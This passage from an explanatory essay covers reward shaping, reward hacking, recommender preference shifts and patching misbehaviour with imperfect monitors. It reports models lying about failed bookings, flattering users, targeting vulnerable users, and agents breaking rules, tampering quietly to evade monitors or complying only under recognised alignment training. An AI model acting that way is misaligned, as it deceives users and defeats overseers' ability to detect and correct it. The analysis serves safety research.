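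When learners are swapped between copies of the prisoner's dilemma, a learner that cooperates still loses 1/2 in reward, but the next learner in that copy receives the gain of 1. Population-based training ranks learners against one another, so cooperation lowers a learner's score and raises a rival's. Swapping also weakens the correlation with the past, because another learner took the previous action in each copy.

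It brought behaviour in both unit tests close to that of learners without an outer loop, and it stopped the Q-learning agents from settling into cooperation. The exception was a population of 10 with selection after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. This may be because repeated copying makes a small population nearly uniform, so a learner tends to behave like its predecessor in an environment.

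In the news simulation, context swapping had no significant effect on the shift under population-based training, and without population-based training it mainly slowed learning. The copies of the simulation begin with the same users but become different over time, so a recommender that has adapted to one set of users moves to another for which its predictions may be wrong. The same problem could arise on a real site that rotated several recommenders among groups of users. The method also assumes that the copies do not affect each other, but users in different groups may talk to one another.

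### How far the toy results carry

The unit tests are deliberately easy to fail. Any agent whose policy is a single probability can cooperate, and it will try both actions many times. If the training method reveals the incentive, the agent will almost certainly pursue it. Good behaviour in larger systems is hard to interpret because the agent may lack the ability to pursue the incentive or may not have explored enough to find it. The unit tests remove both doubts, but because they are so simple, they cannot be used to predict how often a larger system would find a comparable strategy.

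The settings that produced failures are also quite different from common practice. Jaderberg and colleagues used populations of 10 to 80, and in their game experiments each agent took 1 to 10 million steps between selections. Their games start over with each episode, so an agent cannot prepare a better position for the next one. A recommender's users carry over from one day to the next, so the effect is more likely to appear in live services.

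The results do carry over as a warning that a discount factor governs only the inner loop. Even there, when past and present actions are correlated, some of the credit that γ = 0 was supposed to block can get through.

Applying the test to a language model is harder, because the test was designed for learning algorithms and a finished model must be told the goal. In *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, Krueger discusses two ways to do this. A prompt could explain the game, but a failure might then depend on the wording, or the model might be imitating far-sighted people in its training text. Krueger considers it more straightforward to fine-tune the model on the game with γ = 0, and would be much more worried if the model still cooperated after that.

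### Recommenders with longer horizons

Lengthening the inner loop's own horizon can also reveal the incentive to change users. Recommenders have traditionally aimed at the next click, but companies including YouTube and Meta have worked on reinforcement learning for long-term engagement. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared the two approaches on simulated users whose preferences drift towards whatever they expect the site to offer. These simulated users choose less randomly when their preferences fall in either of two regions of the preference space, so a recommender can get more engagement by shifting preferences into those regions.

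The table gives total engagement under each recommender. The second and third rows score the same chosen items using preferences the recommender did not shape.

| Preferences used for scoring | Short horizon | Long horizon | Long horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The users' current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Their initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences they would have had under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

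The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by moving users' preferences into one region. The items users ended up choosing had slightly negative value under their initial preferences. The training objective in the last column also includes the scores in the second and third rows. This largely prevented the shift and reduced engagement somewhat, but it requires estimating what users prefer and how their preferences would have changed anyway.

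The short-horizon recommender pushed users towards the same region, though much less strongly. Its training did not reward it for moving them, so this was a side effect of showing people what they currently liked. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a long-horizon recommender would act on the incentive, and they do not claim that real users would respond as the simulated ones did.

Some newer recommenders learn from simulated users instead of live ones. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) explains that simulation helps because showing a real person one item changes that person's state, so a site cannot compare several items on the same person in the same state. A simulator can hold the user's history fixed and predict engagement with each candidate item. Whether this hides the incentive to change users depends on how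 far ahead the simulator predicts. If it predicts only the reaction to the item itself, training cannot reward an item for its effect on later behaviour.

### Language models trained on user feedback

Developers have begun to train language models on users' reactions as well as paid annotators' judgements. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In each round, they collected conversations with the latest version of the model and trained it on them. The original model behaved well apart from some cases in one task, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

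Only some of the model's learned behavior involved changing the user. When users asked for help with a booking and the tool failed, the model learned to say that the booking had gone through. In conversations that resembled therapy, it learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted approval. These replies earned a good rating immediately, so a shorter horizon would not have removed the incentive. A third task is closer to auto-induced distributional shift. Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the simulation assumed that those who tried it would enjoy it and rate later replies more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to try it.

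The researchers also tried horizons of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with horizons of one or two. They attributed this to unstable training, so the result is weak evidence that long horizons are harmless.

Even when only 2% of the simulated users in the therapy task were vulnerable users who rewarded harmful replies, the model learned to recognise them from their background, gave them harmful replies and behaved properly with the rest. Standard benchmarks for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original.

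Training on feedback from real users has had similar but milder effects. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model at Meta partly on the predicted chance that a user would mark a reply with a heart. In a live test, the version that gave this signal the most weight received 28% more hearts than a version trained without it, but scored somewhat lower on helpfulness and safety. Its tone also became noticeably more bubbly. When the researchers optimized too strongly for hearts, the model began to add closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", since users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation.

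The heart is an immediate reward, but Han and colleagues chose it partly for its link to retention. Among new users, an increase of ten percentage points in the share of replies given hearts on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. Although this longer-term aim influenced the choice of reward, the model is not trained to optimise for retention, because training still credits each reply only with its own predicted heart.

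### Feedback loops without an incentive

These models learned from data that earlier versions had helped to produce. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), which trains models on conversations with users, recommends making this process continuous through an online loop in which a deployed model keeps learning from its own interactions, so that its outputs would affect its later training data.

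A feedback loop between a model and its audience can change both, even if nothing rewards the change. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) first found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. They then trained pairs of identical models on synthetic feedback, with one model learning from an audience of 90% Democrats and the other from an audience of 90% Republicans. On survey questions that divide the parties and had not appeared in training, the paired models chose different answers 12% to 41% of the time, depending on the model family.

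In a simulation, small differences between models attracted different audiences, whose feedback then increased the differences. No model received credit for attracting a partisan audience, and each only fitted the feedback it got. A drift in a service's user base is therefore not enough to show that the service's training has revealed an incentive to cause the drift.

Törnberg and colleagues largely stopped the models from diverging by pooling feedback. In a single set of runs with a small model, the share of differing answers fell from 31.9% with separate audiences to 3.8% when both models learned from the whole population. With pooling, as with context swapping, a model's influence on its own audience no longer feeds back mainly to that model, but pooling does not require models to keep moving between audiences that have drifted apart.

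### Outer loops in current model development

Language-model developers also have outer loops, in which people usually make the selection. Williams and colleagues evaluated the saved version of each model with the highest reward, reasoning that a developer would choose it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) says that developers finish with several variants of a model, produced by different settings or late training stages, and may choose among them by their scores on a public leaderboard based on users' votes. Such selection also favors lucky scores, since submitting identical copies of a model and keeping the best result was enough to raise its published score.

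Han and colleagues also suggest using Meta's predictor of hearts, alongside other checks, to block the release of chat model versions that would do worse. Across ten earlier versions, the predictor's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that users actually gave.

OpenAI used people's reactions to its models both in the training reward and in deciding what to release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company tests many small changes to training separately, combines the promising ones, and tries the result on a small group of users. It looks at their ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. Some expert testers thought the new model felt slightly off, but the users in the trial liked it, and OpenAI released it.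 The released model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it within days.

These outer loops are weaker than those in the unit tests. They choose among a few candidates every few weeks or months, whereas Krueger and colleagues needed large populations and short intervals. Most of the measures also concern a single conversation, in which flattery can win a good rating without changing the user. The GPT-4o episode is therefore evidence that selection by users can let a bad behaviour through, but not that the model had learned to make its users easier to please.

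Patterns of use and retention depend on what users do later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should reduce the reward for flattery if people tire of it. But it would also lengthen the horizon over which a model's effects on its users count, and users who have become dependent on the model or easier to satisfy may raise its long-term score.

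## What extra rewards can and cannot change

When a trained agent misbehaves, designers often change what they reward, as OpenAI planned to do with GPT-4o. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, describe the usual cycle, in which a designer writes a reward function, trains an agent, watches what it does, and edits the reward to remove the unwanted incentive. The edit is often an extra term, such as a penalty for bad behaviour or a bonus for a step towards good behaviour. Adding such terms is called reward shaping. An extra term can remove one incentive while creating another, and some terms provably leave every incentive unchanged.

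### Why designers add rewards

Designers first used shaping to make learning faster. If the only reward comes at the end of a long task, an agent that never finishes has nothing to learn from. The problem is severe for GRPO, which scores each attempt against the average of its group. When every attempt in a group fails, they all match the average, and the model learns nothing from them. *Tev* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) calculates that, with groups of eight, this happens in 66% of groups if the model solves the task 5% of the time, and in 92% if it solves the task 1% of the time.

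Intermediate rewards give an agent feedback before it reaches its final goal. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) lists the agents that mastered the video game Dota 2 among the successes of shaping, the practice of adding such rewards. But an agent can also learn to pursue the intermediate reward for its own sake. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning*, a football-playing agent that gets a bonus for touching the ball might learn to touch it over and over instead of trying to win.

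### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, identified a form of shaping that cannot have this effect. The designer gives every state s a fixed score Φ(s), known as its potential. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The extra reward is the discounted potential of the state the agent enters minus the potential of the state it leaves. Ng and colleagues proved that adding this reward doesn't change which policies are optimal.

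One can see why by adding up the extra rewards over an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, with the usual discounting:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel, making this a telescoping sum. If the final state has a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) is left. If the interaction never ends and γ is below 1, γ^T shrinks towards 0 and the result is the same. Since −Φ(s₀) depends only on where the episode began, the agent's actions cannot change it. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies does not change.

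The same holds for single actions. In a lecture on the paper, Klassen (2016) derives that the return from taking action a in state s becomes Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, so the differences between the actions' returns do not change.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that even an incorrect potential preserves the ranking of policies, provided that all terminal states have a potential of 0 when episodes are finite. Ng and colleagues also proved that any change to the reward other than potential-based shaping or rescaling can make a worse policy optimal in some environment, so a designer needs to know more about the environment to use such a change safely.

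### Potentials in the tampering example

Suppose the designers discover the tampering and try to discourage it with a potential. They assign a potential of −5 to the state in which the agent has altered the sensor and 0 to all other states. The discount factor is 0.9.

Altering the sensor now gives an immediate reward of 0 + 0.9 × (−5) − 0 = −4.5. When the agent makes its false claim on the next step, it leaves the penalised state and gets the 5 back, so the reward for the claim is 2 + 0 − (−5) = 7. The return from tampering is −4.5 + 0.9 × 7 = 1.8, the same as before, and it would still be 1.8 with a potential of −500. The return from honest work is still 1.

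| Extra reward | Altering the sensor | False claim | Return from tampering | Return from honest work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 1.8 | 1 |
| Potential of −5 | −4.5 | 7 | 1.8 | 1 |
| Flat penalty of 1 | −1 | 2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Flat penalty of 1, larger payoff | −1 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1 |

The potential can still delay the agent's discovery that tampering earns more reward. The Q-learning agent from the earlier example starts with estimates of 0 and moves each estimate all the way to its new target. After it tampers once, its estimate for tampering is −4.5, because it has not yet learned what the false claim is worth. If it has also learned that honest work is worth 1, and it picks actions with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of their estimates, it will try tampering again about once in 250 episodes. Without the potential, its estimate for tampering would be 0 and it would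 try again about once in four episodes. In either case, the second attempt raises the estimate to 1.8, and the agent starts to prefer tampering.

Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that this kind of shaping has the same effect on such a learner as changing its starting estimates. The potential of −5 is equivalent to an initial estimate of −5 for every action the agent might take after tampering, which experience then corrects. A policy-gradient method that computes the return of the whole episode avoids even the delay here, because it immediately credits the first act of tampering with 1.8.

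Shaping can also speed up the discovery of a bad behaviour. Klassen notes that learning is easiest when each state's potential equals the best return available from it. In the tampering example, those potentials are 1.8 at the start and 2 once the agent has altered the sensor. Honest work then brings an immediate reward of 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, and altering the sensor brings 0.9 × 2 − 1.8 = 0, so the agent can learn from the first step which option has the higher return. If the designers kept this shaping but trained the agent on immediate rewards alone, the agent would learn to tamper despite its short horizon. The theorem does not rule this out, because it requires shaping and training to use the same discount factor. An overseer's approval can similarly make the immediate reward reflect later value.

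A designer can easily break the requirement that the potential be zero at the end. They might reason that the sensor is still altered after the false claim, and so leave the potential at −5 when the episode ends. The reward for the claim would then be only 2 − 4.5 + 5 = 2.5, and the return from tampering would be −4.5 + 0.9 × 2.5 = −2.25. Honest work would have the higher return, but only because the agent never recovers the full penalty. The extra term would then act as an ordinary penalty, whose effect depends on its size.

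### How large a flat penalty has to be

With a flat penalty, the agent loses a fixed amount for altering the sensor and never gets it back. A penalty of 1 reduces the return on tampering from 1.8 to 0.8. Honest work returns 1, so tampering is no longer optimal.

This lasts only as long as the numbers stay about the same. If the reward for the false claim rises from 2 to more than about 2.22, tampering becomes the better choice again. At 2.5, for example, it returns −1 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 1.25. In practice, the reward might rise because the designers raise the stakes of the task or because the agent finds a way to make several claims with one altered sensor.

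A penalty of 1 is too small if the task is so hard that the agent's honest work succeeds less than 80% of the time. The penalty must also apply every time, but in practice it often depends on someone noticing.

A much larger penalty would leave a wider margin, but it can prevent behavior the designers want. Suppose the sensor is sometimes broken, and opening it to repair it earns a reward of 5 on the next step, which is worth 4.5 after discounting. A penalty of 10 for touching the sensor would stop the agent from both tampering with it and repairing it.

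A potential-based extra reward cannot create a bad incentive, but it also cannot remove one that is already in the reward. Other kinds of extra reward can remove the incentive, but only if their size is right for the situations the agent will meet, and they may create an incentive for some new behaviour.

### Bonuses for going in circles

The classic case of a bonus that backfired is a simulated bicycle. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, wanted an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the bonus on the part of each circle that led towards the goal. (Later papers often describe it as circling the goal.)

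Klassen reduces the problem to a row of four positions leading to a goal. Every ordinary move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. A bonus of 3 for each move forward is meant to help the rider learn the direction. With the bonus, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so each round trip gains 1. Without discounting, a rider who repeats this for long enough collects more reward than one who reaches the goal. The potential-based version gives the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step forward still gives 2, but a step back now gives −4, so a round trip loses 2, as it did with no bonus.

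OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar outcome in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course and none for progress around it. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced. Its agent instead found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

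DeepMind (2020) uses the boat as an example of a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. The targets were part of the game's own scoring and not added by OpenAI, but they worked the same way. Hitting targets normally goes with finishing a race, and the boat earned reward every time it hit one.

Language models have done much the same with rewards for reasoning. Some developers use a second model to score each step of a solution as well as the final answer. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports that models trained this way could raise their return by repeating unnecessary steps. One of its remedies rewards the difference between the scores of adjacent steps, so that most of the terms cancel in the total and repeating steps no longer raises the return. Another caps the score of each step, so that most steps get a reward of 0.

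One-off bonuses are safer than bonuses given at every step, but they are not guaranteed to be safe. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) explains that a one-off bonus for reaching a milestone avoids endless accumulation but can still change which course of action is best. Bonuses at every step are worse in tasks that should end, because an agent can collect more reward by putting off finishing.

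### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

The bicycle and the boat did badly at their tasks, but a misplaced bonus can also produce the worst behaviour available. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, prove this for an environment with three states:

- **The common state**, with a reward of 0. An agent that tries to leave succeeds with a small probability ε at each step and then arrives at the instrumental goal.
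- **The instrumental goal**, with a reward of −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the terminal goal.
- **The terminal goal**, with a large reward of M. From there the agent goes back to the common state.

The measure of success is the average reward per step over an unlimited time. The best policy always moves on. It spends 1/ε steps on average in the common state and then one step at each goal, so a full round takes 1/ε + 2 steps and earns M − 1. Dividing the earnings by the length gives

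ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε)

With ε = 0.01 and M = 20, a round takes 102 steps and the agent earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. Under the worst policy, the agent goes to the instrumental goal and stays there, earning −1 per step.

Suppose the designers try to encourage the agent's progress by giving the instrumental goal a reward of +1 instead of −1. Under this reward, staying there earns 1 per step, while a full round earns 21 in 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step. An agent that maximises this reward therefore stays at the instrumental goal forever, and its true average reward is −1. With these numbers, any reward above about 0.2 for the instrumental goal has the same result, even though the terminal goal gives a reward of 20.

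Marklund and colleagues describe the mistake more generally as confusing reward with value. The value of a state is the total reward expected from that state onwards, relative to the long-run average. The instrumental goal has a negative reward but a high value, because the reward of M comes next. They consider a faulty reward that blends the two, with weight 1 − β on the true reward and β on the value. However small β is, an agent that maximises the blend gets an average of −1 once ε is small enough and M large enough. Their proof requires ε to be below β/3 and M above 9/β², but the effect can occur at less extreme values. In the numerical example, a 7% weight on value is enough.

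The advice to use each state's value as its potential still holds, because potential-based shaping rewards changes in value. The agent gains reward when it reaches the instrumental goal, gets nothing for staying there, and loses the gain if it leaves without making further progress. The faulty reward instead gives the agent the state's full value again at every step.

Designers can make this mistake by hand, but Marklund and colleagues are more concerned about rewards learned from people's choices. When people compare two short sequences, they usually consider where each one is leading, but a standard method of reward learning assumes that they judge only the rewards within the sequences. If people compare single steps, and there is enough data to link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. In the three-state environment, when ε is small, maximising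 this learned reward leads to the average of −1 for any M slightly above 1. Comparisons of longer sequences produce a mixture of reward and value.

An environment is vulnerable when states with high reward are hard to revisit and an agent can stay in, or easily return to, states with high value but poor reward. Marklund and colleagues find both features in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which earlier researchers trained an agent on a learned reward. The agent must climb a ladder on its way to a key and complete the level, after which the game ends and it can earn no more reward. Instead, it stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely.

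One hypothetical example is an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute or so, and then for longer and longer periods. A reward learned from transcripts of these sessions would probably give credit for the short periods. Since a cured patient leaves, a system that maximises this reward might keep asking for short periods and never go further. A provider would notice and correct this fault, but the next version might get stuck at another stage of the treatment.

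The theorem about small β covers only the three-state environment, and Marklund and colleagues expect that real learned rewards will rarely be exact blends of reward and value. Their result disproves the idea that rewarding the steps a person would take always leads to roughly what the person wants, but it does not show how often the ruinous case occurs.

### How closely a reward must match the true objective

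If a potential cannot remove a bad incentive, designers have to change how the reward ranks policies, and they may hope that an approximately correct ranking is safe. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when it is. The paper calls two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, so that switching policies can raise the return under one while lowering it under the other. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and improving the proxy return can never lower the true return.

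The paper illustrates this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each room at 1. A proxy that gives a reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, and nothing for the kitchen, is unhackable, because no plan with a higher proxy score cleans fewer rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. Small differences in what the owner wants can matter too. If the proxy gives 1 for every room and the owner values the attic at 1, the bedroom at 1.5 and the kitchen at 2, the proxy is unhackable. If the owner values the kitchen at 3 instead, the proxy becomes hackable, because it scores the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, although the owner values them at only 2.5.

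These examples assume that the robot either always cleans a room or never does. If it can act at random, the proxy that ignores the kitchen can rank two policies in the opposite order from the true reward. Suppose one policy never cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic with a probability of 0.6, so its proxy score and true score are both 0.6. The other always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic with a probability of 0.5, so its proxy score is 0.5 and its true score is 1.5. Allowing random policies therefore makes this pair of rewards hackable, although it was unhackable before.

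Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens generally. Their theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current step. It applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that the action probabilities of some policy can change slightly in every direction without the policy leaving the set. On such a set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them ranks all the policies equal. The set of all policies qualifies, and it still qualifies when restricted to policies whose return is within a fixed distance of the best, or to policies that are nearly deterministic.

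The theorem does not apply to finite sets of policies, such as the set of all deterministic policies in a finite environment. If at least two policies in a finite set visit states and actions differently, every reward forms an unhackable pair with some other reward that is not constant and ranks the policies differently. Some infinite sets without an open subset also allow such pairs. But neural-network policies normally choose actions with probabilities that training can adjust gradually, so these exceptions are of limited help.

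This means that no shaping term can correct the ranking of policies and also be automatically safe. A potential-based term leaves the ranking unchanged, including any flaws in it. A term that changes the ranking is safe in the strict sense only if the new ranking exactly matches the one given by the true objective.

But the strict sense may be too demanding, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. Their definition counts any pair of policies ranked in the wrong order, even if the difference is tiny or training would never find either policy. It also counts harmless cases. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes might have some policy available that solves climate change but leaves the dishes dirty, and nobody would worry if training failed to find it. Hackable rewards may therefore work well in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from a looser standard, which requires only that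 a proxy correlate with the true reward in the situations that some existing policy encounters.

### Shaping by designers who know the task

The best case for shaping comes from tasks where the designers know exactly what counts as progress. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* observes that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on direct bonuses and penalties that aren't guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

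Hu and colleagues apply shaping to language-model agents that work on long computing tasks, such as rebuilding a company's database from months of messy sales records. For each task, a program creates the correct database and all the correct intermediate stages, then damages the files in known ways and gives them to the agent. After every turn, the program compares the agent's files with the correct ones and computes a progress score Φ between 0 and 1. The agent's reward for the turn is 0.25 times the change in Φ, and it gets a further 1 for submitting a fully correct result.

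As in the theorem, the changes in Φ telescope, so an agent cannot gain by undoing and redoing its work. But Hu and colleagues deliberately break the rule that the potential must end at 0. An agent that runs out of time keeps 0.25 times its final progress score, so a near miss scores higher than a run that achieved nothing. This changes the objective. A finished task scores 1.25 and an unfinished one at most 0.25, but a policy that never succeeds can still average more than one that sometimes does. A policy that succeeds 10% of the time and otherwise makes no progress averages 0.125, while one that always gets 60% of the way and never finishes averages 0.15.

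Several safeguards keep the progress score close to the real aim. A stage earns credit only to the extent that the stages it depends on are correct. Hu and colleagues tried 14 ways of gaming the score on each task and rejected the task if any of them earned credit. The code that measures progress is separate from the code that judges the final result, so an error in one does not carry over to the other. The resulting model, with 27 billion parameters, solved 28% of the tasks in a computing and mathematics benchmark within five attempts. It solved 65% more than the model it started from and matched GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, though the gain reflects the new training tasks as well as the shaping.

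The designers have such detailed knowledge because they built the tasks themselves. When designers start with an existing task and a flawed reward, they can ask people to judge the agent's behaviour and learn the size of the correction from the answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues collect preferences between runs of the trained agent and runs of a safe reference policy, then use them to fit an extra term that mainly lowers rewards that were too high. Correcting a few transitions may be enough. In the tampering example, reducing the reward for a false claim at an altered sensor from 2 to 0 would be enough.

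On the benchmarks of Pan and colleagues, including the traffic simulation with the blocked slip road, this method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. But the preferences came from a simulated judge with access to the true reward, so the experiments did not test whether people would recognise the bad runs. The method also works only if the exploit appears in the runs that people compare. If the agent has not yet found the sensor, no comparison will include tampering, and the reward of 2 for a false claim may remain.

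## Why penalising detected misbehaviour can leave the incentive in place

A flat penalty, unlike a potential-based term, can remove the incentive for a bad behaviour, but only if the overseer (the person or system that judges the agent's actions during training) notices the behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues call the usual cycle of noticing bad behaviour and changing the reward "patching", and it is how developers currently handle most reward hacking. Whether patching works depends on how often the overseer notices the behaviour, and training can change how often that happens.

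### When a violation pays

Suppose that breaking a rule raises an agent's return by g compared with following it. A monitor detects a violation with probability q, and each detection costs the agent a penalty p. If the agent keeps its gain even when the monitor catches it, a violation changes its expected return by g − qp. The violation therefore pays whenever

g > qp

Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, trace this condition to Becker's 1968 work on the economics of crime. Under it, a heavier penalty can make up for rarer inspection. The penalty has to exceed g/q, so the minimum penalty doubles if q halves.

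In the tampering example with γ = 0.9, tampering returns 1.8 and honest work returns 1, so g is 0.8. Suppose the agent loses 1 as soon as the monitor catches it tampering. If the monitor catches 90% of cases, tampering returns 1.8 − 0.9 = 0.9 and honest work is better. If it catches half, tampering returns 1.3 and is better. The two returns are equal when the monitor catches 80% of cases (q = 0.8).

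Disqualification is a weaker sanction, because detection then cancels the gain but adds no further penalty. The expected change in return is (1 − q)g, which is positive unless detection is certain. Gans and Holden find this fault in the OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation whose agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The agents had little to lose by breaking the rules, because they expected at worst to lose the credit for a task, and most of the tasks they discussed had never been solved by any OpenAI model.

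### Training changes the probability of detection

The probability q also depends on how the agent breaks the rule. Suppose the agent can tamper with the sensor in two ways, a conspicuous one that the monitor catches 90% of the time and a quiet one that it catches 30% of the time.

| Penalty | Return from conspicuous tampering | Return from quiet tampering | Return from honest work |
|---|---|---|---|
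| 1 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 3 | −0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |

A penalty of 1 stops conspicuous tampering, but quiet tampering still raises the agent's expected reward. A penalty of 3 stops both. If the agent then finds a way of tampering that the monitor catches only 10% of the time, the penalty would have to exceed 8 to stop it.

Training can push the agent towards quiet tampering even if the agent does not understand the monitor. Suppose the penalty is 1 and the agent at first works honestly in 80% of episodes, tampers conspicuously in 18% and tampers quietly in 2%. Its average return is about 0.99. A policy-gradient method makes quiet tampering more frequent, because it returns 1.5, and conspicuous tampering less frequent, because it returns 0.9. Later, the agent might tamper quietly in 40% of episodes and never conspicuously. Tampering would then have doubled, but the share of episodes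 with an alarm would have fallen from 16.8% to 12%, so designers who judged the patch by the number of alarms would think it was working.

False alarms limit how much designers can raise the penalty. If the monitor also flags honest work with probability f, the agent gains by tampering whenever g > (q − f)p. With q = 0.3 and f = 0.1, the penalty has to exceed 4 to deter tampering, and at that level honest work returns only 0.6. At a penalty of 10, honest work returns 0, so the agent does no better than if it refused the task.

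More auditing can also lower the chance of catching an agent that keeps breaking the rules. In Gans and Holden's model, stronger auditing deters some agents, but those that continue to break the rules try harder to hide it. Training can have a similar effect on a single model, as in the loan-application experiment, where a model learns to get a forbidden fact past a monitor.

### An incentive analysis of safety rules

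Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, applies this kind of reasoning to training language-model agents. Baum starts with the Hugging Face break-in, where a model able to carry out a complex attack acted against safety instructions it seemed to understand, and argues that we should expect this from training that optimises reward.

In the analysis, an agent receives a reward for accomplishing its mission and a penalty when an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation. If violations still increase expected reward after accounting for penalties, training can favour agents that treat safety rules as obstacles to get around rather than as evidence of what the people who wrote them wanted.

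The difference matters most in cases the rule's wording doesn't cover. Suppose the rule in the tampering example is "do not open the sensor". An agent that treats the rule as evidence of what the designers want can infer that they want true readings, and will not falsify a reading by some other means. One that treats it as an obstacle has learned only that opening the sensor sometimes reduces its reward. Both agents leave the sensor closed when the monitor is reliable, so their behaviour under those conditions would not distinguish them.

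Baum also argues that reward can favour motivated reasoning, in which a model builds a case for a convenient conclusion, even if nobody scores the reasoning. This may happen because training methods such as GRPO reinforce every token of a successful answer. If a model wrongly reasons that a rule does not apply and then earns reward by breaking it, training reinforces that reasoning along with the violation.

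Developers also train models directly to respect safety rules. Baum objects that an agent may learn to comply only where it recognises this alignment training. Suppose the penalty is 2 and the monitor catches every violation in alignment training but only 30% in task training. A violation then returns −0.2 in alignment training and 1.2 in task training, while compliance returns 1 in both. An agent that cannot tell the two apart gets a higher return by complying if more than one episode in seven is alignment training. An agent that can tell them apart gets the highest return by complying in alignment training and breaking the rule elsewhere, however much alignment training the developers add.

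Baum concludes that further training can make an agent less safe by making it better at evading the monitor. Improving the monitor helps, but it leads to a contest in which even one loss for developers may be unacceptable if the agent could cause major harm.

### How well the assumptions hold

It is safe to assume that the monitor is imperfect. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026) describes a test from Meta in which models search 169 logs of AI research agents for the commands that constitute cheating. A typical log has more than a million characters and contains one such command. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.88 out of 100 on F1, which accounts for both missed cheats and false alarms. Most others scored below 53. Finding the exact command is harder than flagging a suspicious run, so these scores do not translate directly into a value of q.

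It is less certain that violations must still pay after penalties, since developers control the rewards. Gans and Holden show that even rare audits can deter every type of agent in their model under three conditions:

- Evidence of the violation survives attempts to conceal it.
- The agent cannot find out before acting whether it faces an audit.
- The developer can make the penalty larger than the reward for the task.

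If an agent can erase the evidence of its misbehaviour and still gain overall, no penalty or audit frequency deters every type of agent. Developers then have to make concealment harder or reduce the gain from misbehaving, g, for example by giving an agent credit for stopping when it has no authorised way to continue.

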